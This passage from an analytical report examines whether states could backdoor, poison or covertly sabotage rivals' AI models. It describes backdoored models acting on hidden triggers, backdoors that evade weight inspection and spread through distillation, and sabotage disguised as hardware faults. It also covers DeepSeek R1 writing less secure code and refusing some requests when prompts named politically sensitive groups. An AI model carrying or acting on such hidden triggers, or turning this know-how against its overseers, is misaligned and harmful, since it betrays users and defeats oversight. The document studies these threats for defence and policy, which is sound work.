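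Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the investigator knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for but not what triggered it. One method tried each of some 24,000 words and fragments and ranked them by how often they set off the misbehaviour. The researchers put the real trigger on the list, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. Even so, the trigger ranked first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor.

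Sometimes the trigger was hard to distinguish from false alarms. In one model, a typical random word overcame refusals 53% of the time. A word that makes a model misbehave may therefore be a sign of poor safety training rather than tampering, and a government that accused a rival on such evidence could be blaming the rival for a domestic developer's mistake.

Other methods examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared suspect models with the clean model they came from and correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 small models. The basic method wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with different settings, but a corrected version flagged none. However, an attacker who knew about the test and trained the model to pass it evaded detection every time, without weakening the backdoor.

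Khilar also reviews mathematical proofs that, in some kinds of neural network, an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no practical inspection of the weights would find it. The proofs apply to an attacker who constructs the weights directly, not to an outsider who can only poison data. A supplier or intruder may therefore be able to hide a backdoor better than someone posting text on the web.

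Developers can also watch for triggers while people use the model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports false alarms on 5.2% to 7.6% of harmless prompts to masked diffusion models with no backdoor. These models fill in gaps throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. At a 5% rate, a service that handled a million harmless prompts a day would raise 50,000 false alarms daily.

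*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a model's output with a smaller model's predictions of its next words. Unusual disagreement between the two suggests a trigger, although short, harmless answers can also produce it. The monitor is more likely to miss backdoors that work only some of the time, and it may miss a backdoor that the smaller model shares.

### Removing a backdoor

Several new methods try to disable a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), an article on a Russian security site, describes three:

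- **Cleaning an add-on.** Many companies adapt a model by training a small set of extra weights. Researchers identified the changes in these weights that carried the backdoor's influence and removed them.
- **Isolating the behaviour.** During training, researchers steered the malicious behaviour into a separate block of the network, which the developer could then turn off.
- **Planting test backdoors.** Researchers planted their own backdoors in copies of the suspect model to see which components those backdoors shared. They suppressed the same components in the suspect model and retrained it lightly.

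Antipov reports that the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10% in some tests, while the models kept most of their abilities.

Some backdoors are harder to remove than others. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the models' attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, the success rate of a backdoor that suppressed refusals fell from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But a backdoor that made answers hostile survived even when the researchers deleted 90% of the weights, by which point the models scored no better than chance on that test.

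Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not be enough either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that internal features can identify a trigger almost perfectly without controlling what the model does next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews successful detection and removal experiments and concludes that none provides a general certificate. Developers therefore can't yet prove that a model has no backdoor, though they may be able to prove that it has one.

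### Successors and copies

A developer could discard a suspect model and train a new one from scratch. None of these experiments tested whether a backdoor would reappear in the new model, so what follows is inference. A backdoor that existed only in the old weights would disappear. But poisoned text could still be in the developer's stored data or on the web, and the new model might learn the same backdoor from it, even with a larger dataset.

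Many new products aren't trained from scratch. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, an American company that built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. They don't suggest that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor, but building on an existing model could carry a backdoor from a model built in one country into software used in another.

Developers also train models to imitate other models, which is called distillation. The "student" model may learn from the "teacher" model's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with teachers that refused every request containing a trigger. Students that learned from the teacher's text refused at most 3% of triggered requests. The figure was between 19% and 85.5% for students that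 learned from its probabilities on ordinary instructions, although they had seen no examples of the backdoor at work.

A backdoor transfers poorly through text when the training prompts lack the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) shows that existing backdoors don't reliably survive distillation, but that an attacker who anticipates which data the student model will use can design one that does.

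Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, put triggers in 2% of the prompts used to train a student model from a teacher model. A student that learned from the teacher's text produced the harmful behaviour on 56.7% of triggered prompts. The rate was 89.2% with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each word. With triggers in 0.5% of prompts, on-policy distillation still gave rates between 31.7% and 71.7%, depending on the models. The backdoor spread even when the researchers removed every harmful answer the student wrote during training, so a developer who checked only the student's training answers would miss it.

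Subliminal learning, the effect behind Phantom Transfer, can also pass a backdoor from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student model on number sequences the teacher generated, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. The teacher and student shared a base model, as a company's successive models sometimes do.

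A rival that copies a model through a public chat service usually sees only the model's text, but anyone who downloads the weights can also get the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. Backdoors in openly available models may therefore spread to more of the models derived from them.

### Aiming a backdoor

An attacker would want a backdoor to work on the intended target and nowhere else. In laboratory tests, triggers can be quite precise. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports success rates above 94% for triggers made of ordinary words. When the trigger combined two or more words, harmless requests set it off at most 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a million harmless requests would set off the backdoor up to 3,000 times, and any of these could alert the victim.

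Backdoors also tend to respond to inputs other than the trigger the attacker planted. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases that referred to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single fragment of a five-part trigger worked about half the time. They suggest that an attacker could make the trigger more exact with extra training. Someone who only posts text on the web can't test and correct a model this way.

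The everyday trigger that Hu and colleagues used worked just as well on file paths that never appeared in the poisoned text, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the target's exact file names. But a company's name may also appear in file paths on its customers' and suppliers' computers, and a trigger this flexible could cause damage there too.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model can itself trigger a backdoor. Such a backdoor could affect anyone who fine-tunes the model, whether or not they were the intended target.

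### Confirming it and switching it off

An attacker who tries the trigger on a released model and fails a few times learns little about whether the backdoor survived. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the rare trigger worked on 1.8% of single tries, so an attacker would need to try about 165 different requests for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor work once. In the weakest of the three training runs, the rate was 0.2%, which would require about 1,500 requests. For the everyday trigger, five requests would probably be enough. Each test also puts the trigger in the developer's records.

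A backdoor in a private model might reveal itself by contacting the attacker. The planted command in this experiment downloaded a program from the attacker's server, so a successful attack would leave a trace there and give the victim a server address to investigate. A victim who blocked unapproved downloads could stop the attack without finding the backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, because this works whatever the trigger is.

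The server also gives the attacker some control after the model's release. Hu and colleagues point out that the attacker can replace the program at any time without changing the model. The attacker could presumably end the operation by swapping in a harmless program. But the model would still try to download whatever was at that address, and anyone else who gained control of the server could use the backdoor.

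Many backdoors would have no such switch. If a model gives slanted answers or writes insecure code when it sees a trigger, the harmful behaviour is in its weights, and the attacker can't remove it from copies that other people hold. The attacker can stop supplying a rare trigger but can't stop an everyday one from appearing, even if the two governments have settled their dispute.

### Keeping it away from everyone else

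Any developer can collect poisoned text from the public web, including developers in allied countries and the attacker's own. The attacking government could tell its own developers what to filter out, but each warning would increase the risk of a leak. Warning allies would mean admitting the operation to them. If it warned nobody, its own hospitals and ministries could be using models with the backdoor meant for a rival.

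The attacker couldn't keep the backdoor to itself either, because anyone who discovered the trigger could use it, including criminals and other governments. Several attackers could also tamper with the same model independently. Sanderson and colleagues planted backdoors with different triggers at two stages of training. In one of their two set-ups, both backdoors affected the model's answers, and the one planted later had the stronger effect.

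An intruder who poisons one developer's private data has a better chance of confining the damage to that developer's models. The backdoor could still spread if the developer released a poisoned model's weights or another company trained a model on its outputs.

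## Can a rival's training be slowed or spoiled without detection?

A saboteur could probably delay a rival's training by days or weeks without anyone suspecting an attack, because large training runs often break down for innocent reasons. A delay of several months would be much harder to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists covert operations that "degrade training runs" among the ways a state could hold back a rival's AI project, and describes such projects as relatively easy to sabotage.

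Unlike a backdoor, sabotage aimed at delay doesn't have to survive later training. It works immediately, and it succeeds even if the developer later repairs all the damage, as long as the repairs take time. But it makes training slower or the model worse, and developers constantly measure both training speed and model quality.

### What developers watch

The most important measurement is the loss, which is higher when the model predicts its training data badly. It normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so a sudden spike or an early flattening suggests that something is wrong. Developers also save checkpoints and test them on text the model hasn't seen and on standard benchmarks. Before a large run, they usually train smaller models and use the results to predict the large model's loss. This helps them notice a run that proceeds smoothly but does worse than predicted.

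Developers also track speed, including the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that does useful work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, check changes to their training software. They sometimes rerun the last several steps to make sure the new loss curve matches the old one exactly.

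As Banerjee and Aarne point out, such checks would quickly expose crude tampering with the weights, and setting weights to zero would also leave the zeros in the file. Bugs and inefficiencies in the training software, which they left out of their study, could be harder to find. A bug present from the start would cause no sudden jump. If it also affected the smaller models, the developer would underestimate how well the large one should perform and might see nothing unusual.

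### Training runs break down anyway

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips over 54 days. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, or more than 450 over the run. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 27 minutes.

ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents in its language-model training over three months. About 17% were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Most of the others produced a clear error message, which engineers usually noticed within about a minute and traced within 15 minutes. But in 11% of incidents, the job froze, slowed down or produced invalid numbers with no indication of the cause. Engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one frozen job by hand.

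Sabotage could produce the same symptoms as ordinary faults, and engineers would have little reason to suspect it first. In one month of large jobs, Wan and colleagues counted 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to use, an error that sabotage could also cause. Faulty equipment or system software caused 21 of them, and mistakes in the engineers' own code caused 41. The makers of Stuxnet and fast16, earlier programs for sabotaging nuclear and scientific work, also relied on their victims blaming ordinary faults.

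When a training job fails, ByteDance often restarts it without finding the exact cause, because thousands of chips would sit idle during the search. Its system instead removes a whole group of suspect machines or returns to an earlier version of the code. With these methods, a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. Quick recovery limits the damage a saboteur can do, but it also means a developer could undo an attack without learning about it.

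### Errors without an error message

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in a 54-day training run to such corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible.

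Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had kept out of service because of silent corruption. They trained identical models on these machines and on healthy ones. During pretraining, the loss was almost the same on both, even as the weights drifted apart. When they fine-tuned an existing model, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines. But on one faulty machine the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%.

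Accidental corruption in these tests was therefore usually either harmless or obvious, and neither would help a saboteur much. A saboteur who chose where to introduce errors might do better. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults in different parts of two small models with about 130 million parameters. Many faults produced large spikes in the loss that later faded. Faults in one part of the attention mechanism barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. However, the study judged lasting damage against the variation among clean runs, whose final losses differed by less than 0.0005, so an effect could exceed that variation and still be too small to matter to a rival.

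Developers can catch many of these faults by repeating calculations. Xia and colleagues ran the most vulnerable calculations twice and compared the results. Together with their other protections, this lengthened training by 1.65% to 6.76%. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) looked for suspicious changes to the weights and repeated the latest training step when they found one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. But both methods work only if the fault doesn't recur in the same way. If someone had altered the training software, the repeated calculation would probably produce the same wrong result.

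### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training. This was a private dispute, but it suggests that someone with inside access might go undetected for a long time.

According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The company said this had disrupted only a research project, not its official projects or other business. It sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology.

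Rumours put the damage higher. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gave a figure of $10 million in the headline. ByteDance said claims of more than 8,000 affected chips and losses above $10 million were seriously exaggerated, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the former intern's new company.

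A Beijing court ordered the former intern, Tian Keyu, to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, but rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed. The case was still pending in October 2026, when 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compared the two sides' accounts.

Tian admits interfering but says he did so only about five times in ten days. He says he was stopping the jobs of another intern who had been shutting down other people's programs, and he denies competing for computing power. Several former colleagues say the disruption lasted about four months, starting with a research project that used no more than 100 chips and then moving to a more important project to build a video generator.

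The colleagues' account, relayed by the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), starts in March 2024. They say that jobs stopped without explanation, the loss jumped suddenly, and the same code worked only some of the time. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause. The colleagues also allege that Tian's scripts restored the original modification times of altered files to make the failures look random. 快科技 cautions that these are one side's allegations, which the original evidence and the courts would have to settle.

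The colleagues say they found the cause by chance. On 30 July, while investigating another failure, someone noticed changes to the data-loading code on one machine. According to login records, only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The colleagues also say he had been taking part in the team's meetings about the failures.

If this account is right, the usual measurements showed early on that something was wrong, but it took the login records to show that a person was causing it. A foreign intelligence service that used stolen credentials could leave a login record pointing to an innocent employee. But a company would probably investigate much harder if the same failures affected its most important model.

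Open destruction is easier to recognise. IT之家 (2026), another Chinese technology site, reported that an engineer in Beijing was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison in the city's first criminal case over damage to AI models. In what appears to be the same case, OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) describes an engineer who erased models and training data to free server space for personal use. Deleting files can stop work immediately, but the victim knows the files are gone and can look for whoever deleted them.

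### How much time a loss buys

A rough calculation shows how much a state could gain by wasting a rival's resources. Suppose the rival's effective compute, meaning its computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows by a factor *g* each year. If sabotage wastes a fraction *f* of it, the rival has only 1 − *f* of what it would have had. Growth makes up the loss after *d* years, when (1 − *f*) × *g*^*d* = 1. Solving for the delay gives:

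*d* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2025 that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. Better chips and algorithms would add to that growth, so *g* = 2 is probably too low. The table also uses *g* = 4 as a working assumption and *g* = 10 for very rapid progress.

| Effective compute lost | Delay if *g* = 2 | Delay if *g* = 4 | Delay if *g* = 10 |
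|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 5% | 27 days | 14 days | 8 days |
| 10% | 55 days | 28 days | 17 days |
| 30% | 188 days | 94 days | 57 days |

The faster the rival is progressing, the less a given loss of compute delays it. The delay also doesn't build up from year to year. If *g* is 4 and a saboteur wastes 5% of the rival's compute every year, the rival stays about two weeks behind where it would have been. Once the sabotage stops, the rival can use all its compute for the next model and recover most of the lost time. To maintain the delay, the saboteur must therefore continue the operation and keep risking discovery.

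The formula leaves out researchers' time, which may be scarcer than chips. If sabotage made a good idea fail in testing, the developer might abandon it and lose far more than the compute spent on the test. But a saboteur couldn't easily predict which experiments would matter or whether another team would retry the idea.

### Which losses a developer would notice

A 1% loss would be easy to miss. In ByteDance's best case, where a job is productive 97% of the time, it would lower that figure to about 96%. But with *g* at 4, it would delay the rival by less than three days.

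A loss of 5% would lower the figure to about 92%, more than doubling the unproductive time. One extra silent fault a week could do this if each one stopped the whole job for eight hours, or 4.8% of a week. Google estimates that such faults normally occur once every week or two, so the extra ones would double or triple the usual number. Engineers would notice that the cluster had become unreliable, but they might spend weeks replacing machines and checking software before anyone considered sabotage.

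At 30%, only about 68% of the job's time would be productive. A three-month run would lose almost a month, and managers would want an explanation. They might still blame bad hardware at first, but a loss that large would justify checking login records and comparing every piece of software with a trusted copy.

A saboteur might hide a larger slowdown by making the software inefficient from the start, so that the developer never saw it run at full speed. But Wan and colleagues describe engineers who keep measuring and improving their software throughout a run that lasts months. Any of them could remove the inefficiency while trying to save money, even without realising that someone had put it there.

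Suspicion can also slow a developer down. If a company permanently adopted protections like those Xia and colleagues tested, the extra training time would set it back by 4 to 17 days when *g* is 4. A state could therefore impose a small delay just by making its rival fear sabotage, although this would put the rival on its guard.

Concealment suits a state that needs only a short delay, perhaps because the two countries are almost level or because it expects to release an important model within weeks. A state that is far behind needs a much longer delay. To delay a rival by a year when *g* is 4, it would have to waste three-quarters of the rival's effective compute, and no developer would blame bad luck for a loss that large for long.

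## Has anyone tampered with a rival's AI yet?

No government is known to have publicly accused another of poisoning a frontier model. Researchers and journalists have described several incidents as attacks on AI training, but most of these involve propaganda, censorship or copying. The clearest confirmed case of interference with training is still the ByteDance intern's, which was a dispute inside one company.

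### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned that the sites seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than people, Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The nonprofit called this tactic "LLM grooming".

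The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of the idea. According to the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. NewsGuard found that the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. On one day in April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim.

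Part of the gap comes from how the two teams asked questions and counted answers. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own study was small and used only English.

They blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. But a government could deliberately create or fill a data void, and text planted about an obscure subject would surface when someone asked about it, so the pattern fits deliberate planting as well.

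Neither test shows that the network changed any model's weights. Chatbots that search the web can cite an article they found seconds earlier, even if it was never in their training data. To find out whether training or search was responsible, an auditor would have to turn off the search function or look for the articles in the training data.

The network's articles can get into that data through other sites that cite them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes how the research group and the Finnish company CheckFirst found that Wikipedia pages often cited Pravda sites. There is also some evidence of intent. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American who became a Kremlin propagandist, as saying that promoting Russian narratives could "change global AI". His statement shows what he hoped for, but not who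 directed the network or whether it worked.

The response has been mild. France exposed the network a year before the American Sunlight Project warned about the risk to AI, and the European Union has sanctioned its domains. TildeOpen's developers removed those domains and other Russian state propaganda from their training data, and believed they were the first to do so. But blocking known websites catches only some of the material. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist missed most pages supporting Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream websites also carried those narratives.

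### State media in training data

Governments can also influence foreign models openly. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

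They tested whether this material could affect a model by training an existing 13-billion-parameter model further on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. They also put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, and human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. This result is consistent with the training experiment, but it can't isolate the cause because Chinese and English training data differ in many ways.

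These tests of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. In a later test published on solomonmg, the website of one of the researchers, newer models completed phrases from Chinese state media substantially more often than the older ones.

The mix of state media in training data is changing too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state-owned and state-funded outlets in two large training datasets. In English, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump in that share happened mainly because independent public broadcasters blocked AI developers from collecting their pages. State media of every kind made up only 0.19% of the English data in 2025, but they supplied 7.8% of the Belarusian data and 17.8% of the Uyghur data.

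This is influence, but it is hard to call tampering, because the outlets publish openly, mostly for human readers, and developers choose to collect their articles. Those articles would still give a covert campaign some cover. Evaluators who found that a model favoured Beijing would have to rule out ordinary state media as the cause before suspecting a secret operation, and planted articles might look much like the rest.

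### Pliny and DeepSeek

The incident that most resembles a real backdoor involves one person and no government. Someone using the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne state that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories.

The first-hand account is weaker evidence than that. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) describe a prompt mentioning Pliny that made R1 drop its restrictions. It worked without an internet connection, so R1 couldn't have looked Pliny up. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks, which covered more than 25 models. They also note that in July 2024 someone in an online discussion predicted that planted text would take about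 six months to affect new models, and that R1 appeared roughly six months later.

But Figueroa and Pliny inferred this from the model's behaviour, without seeing DeepSeek's training data. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news articles or social media. The prompt also asked the model to break its rules, and R1 might have obeyed a similar request that named nobody. Repeating the prompt with an invented name would be a simple test, but they don't report trying it. They also give no response from DeepSeek.

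The prediction about timing is weak evidence, because developers release new models every few months. The account also doesn't show that Pliny posted the collection to affect DeepSeek in particular. It is plausible that the jailbreaks got into R1's training data and made the model easier to misuse. If so, someone with no inside access affected a leading Chinese model using almost no resources. But only DeepSeek could confirm this, by searching its data or by training a comparable model without the collection.

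### Insecure code from DeepSeek

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This looked like a backdoor with a political trigger. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the user that were irrelevant to the programming, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". They ran every prompt five times, which gave 30,250 answers from each model, and had another model judge whether the code was secure. The judge identified insecure code with 91% accuracy on a sample that a person had also scored.

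R1's code was vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt included no description, and 27.2% of the time when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative change. The absolute difference is about eight percentage points. R1 gave 250 answers for each description, so 68 programs were vulnerable in the Tibet case, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions, and chance alone would push a few of them well above average. The wider pattern is better evidence than this one example, since CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

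CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. R1 could then have learned to associate these groups with something bad, and behaved worse in general when they came up. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model to behave in one narrow way unexpectedly changes how it behaves elsewhere. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

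CrowdStrike didn't have enough information to determine the cause. Even if the political training was to blame, nobody had tampered with a rival's model, because DeepSeek was training its own. But the case shows how easily an accusation of tampering could be mistaken. To a foreign customer, a side effect of censorship and a weak backdoor would look much the same. The Ukrainian Week's article, for instance, presents R1's behaviour and the Pravda network together as examples of data poisoning by authoritarian states.

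### Spoiling answers to hinder copying

American officials now recommend something close to data poisoning as a defence. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of training their models on vast numbers of answers from American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies advise American developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect such copying, to make the copying less useful. According to Hsiao's *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (2026), the agencies want developers to do this without telling the user.

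These methods are called antidistillation. The developer tries to give answers that teach a student model little, or teach it the wrong things. For example, it might give a correct solution with misleading reasoning, which would matter to a company trying to copy the model's reasoning. The agencies report that the Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. The companies would therefore probably catch crude errors, and subtle ones might do little damage.

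The agencies' advice doesn't prove that any company has followed it. But a developer that did would be secretly corrupting a rival's training data to make the rival's model worse, which is model sabotage as defined here. The developer would have a stronger excuse than most saboteurs, because it would be changing only its own answers and harming only rivals that had broken its terms of use by copying those answers.

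That excuse depends on identifying the right users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Fox News. If a service had ten million honest accounts and its detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, 10,000 innocent customers would also get spoiled answers. Some of them might use those answers in hospitals or in software that other people rely on.

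Defensive poisoning could still set a precedent for broader tampering by other governments. Many website owners object when AI companies collect their pages. A government could tell its publishers to show corrupted text to foreign developers' collection software and call this protection against theft. Developers might also do more than make copies worse, planting behaviour that lets them identify or control a copied model. The agencies recommend only reducing the benefit of copying, but a rival that found altered answers in its training data would have trouble telling whether the developer had stopped there.

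China's Commerce Ministry objected to the advisory when asked about it the next day. The question mentioned the recommended defences, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The quoted threat is about suppression in general and doesn't specifically mention altered answers.

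### What governments accuse each other of

The main American accusations concern theft. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that foreign copying produced cheap models that seemed to match American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That summer, American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying American models to build Kimi K3. The Chinese government's denial was its first direct response to that accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

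In their September advisory, the agencies went further, concluding that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. But copying is closer to espionage than to sabotage. The advisory's closest claim to manipulation is that the Chinese company MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming agent into believing it was a MiniMax product. That would have affected the agent's answers to MiniMax but not the agent's weights.

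Chinese officials have mostly warned about what American AI might do. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's infrastructure. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen didn't claim anyone had used either model against China.

Chen's ministry had also warned Chinese developers in June about grey-market services that resell access to foreign models. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that the ministry was worried about privacy breaches and illicit trade in data. The American agencies say that Chinese companies use a similar grey market to copy American models. Whoever runs such a service can read the answers passing through it and could presumably change them too. The reseller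 could then poison the model of a company that trained on those answers, and the company might blame the American developer.

China has been willing to accuse the United States of hacking, so a general reluctance to accuse it doesn't explain why China hasn't alleged poisoning. In October 2025, China's security ministry alleged that the US National Security Agency had stolen data from staff of the national time service and had tried to break into a key timing system. The ministry said it had evidence but didn't include it in its post, according to Fortune (2025). It could probably make a similar claim about a poisoned model if it wanted to.

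Headlines sometimes suggest that such accusations exist. *China's Three-Front War on American AI* (Eastman, 2026) uses "sabotage" in the title, but opens with a likely Chinese campaign to turn Americans against data centres. An accusation from a smaller country, or one that the international press missed, may have escaped notice.

### What the lack of known cases can show

The simplest explanation is that states have made few serious attempts or none. Frontier models may only recently have become important enough to be worth the risk of tampering. When Banerjee and Aarne wrote, they saw no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI.

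The public record can't rule out that a state has already tampered with a rival's AI, because a case becomes public only if someone discovers the tampering, works out who did it and decides to say so. If victims discovered 30% of operations, identified the culprit in half of those, and published half of the cases they identified, only 7.5% of operations would become public. At that rate, if states had carried out ten operations, there would be a 46% chance that none had become public.

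More generally, if each operation has a probability *q* of becoming public, the chance of seeing none after *n* operations is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The probabilities in the table are assumptions, since nobody has measured *q*.

| Chance that one operation becomes public | No public case after 3 operations | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
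| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

The lack of public cases would be good evidence that states had attempted very few operations if half of all operations became public, but almost no evidence if only 1% did. The formula also treats operations as independent, although one discovery could lead investigators to others that used the same method.

*q* probably varies with the method. An attacker who plants comments across the web needs many attempts, as Graf and colleagues found, and leaves text where moderators and outside researchers can see it. An intruder who alters private post-training data leaves evidence only inside the company, which may not want its customers to know. If a backdoor is never used, nobody has a reason to look for it. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence against large, clumsy campaigns on the public web than against a few careful operations inside companies.

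It is still unclear whether states would tolerate such tampering. Governments have responded to the Pravda network with exposure and sanctions, and to copying with warnings and threats. No government is known to have found that a rival poisoned one of its own frontier models, so none has had to choose between retaliating and tolerating it.

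## How did states respond to earlier secret sabotage of their research?

States that discovered secret sabotage of their technical programmes have usually played it down, and some victims may never have discovered it. The nearest precedents for tampering with AI training come from nuclear research, missile tests and stolen industrial technology. Iran, the best-documented victim, never publicly called secret sabotage an armed attack, but it may have retaliated against banks and an oil company.

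### fast16

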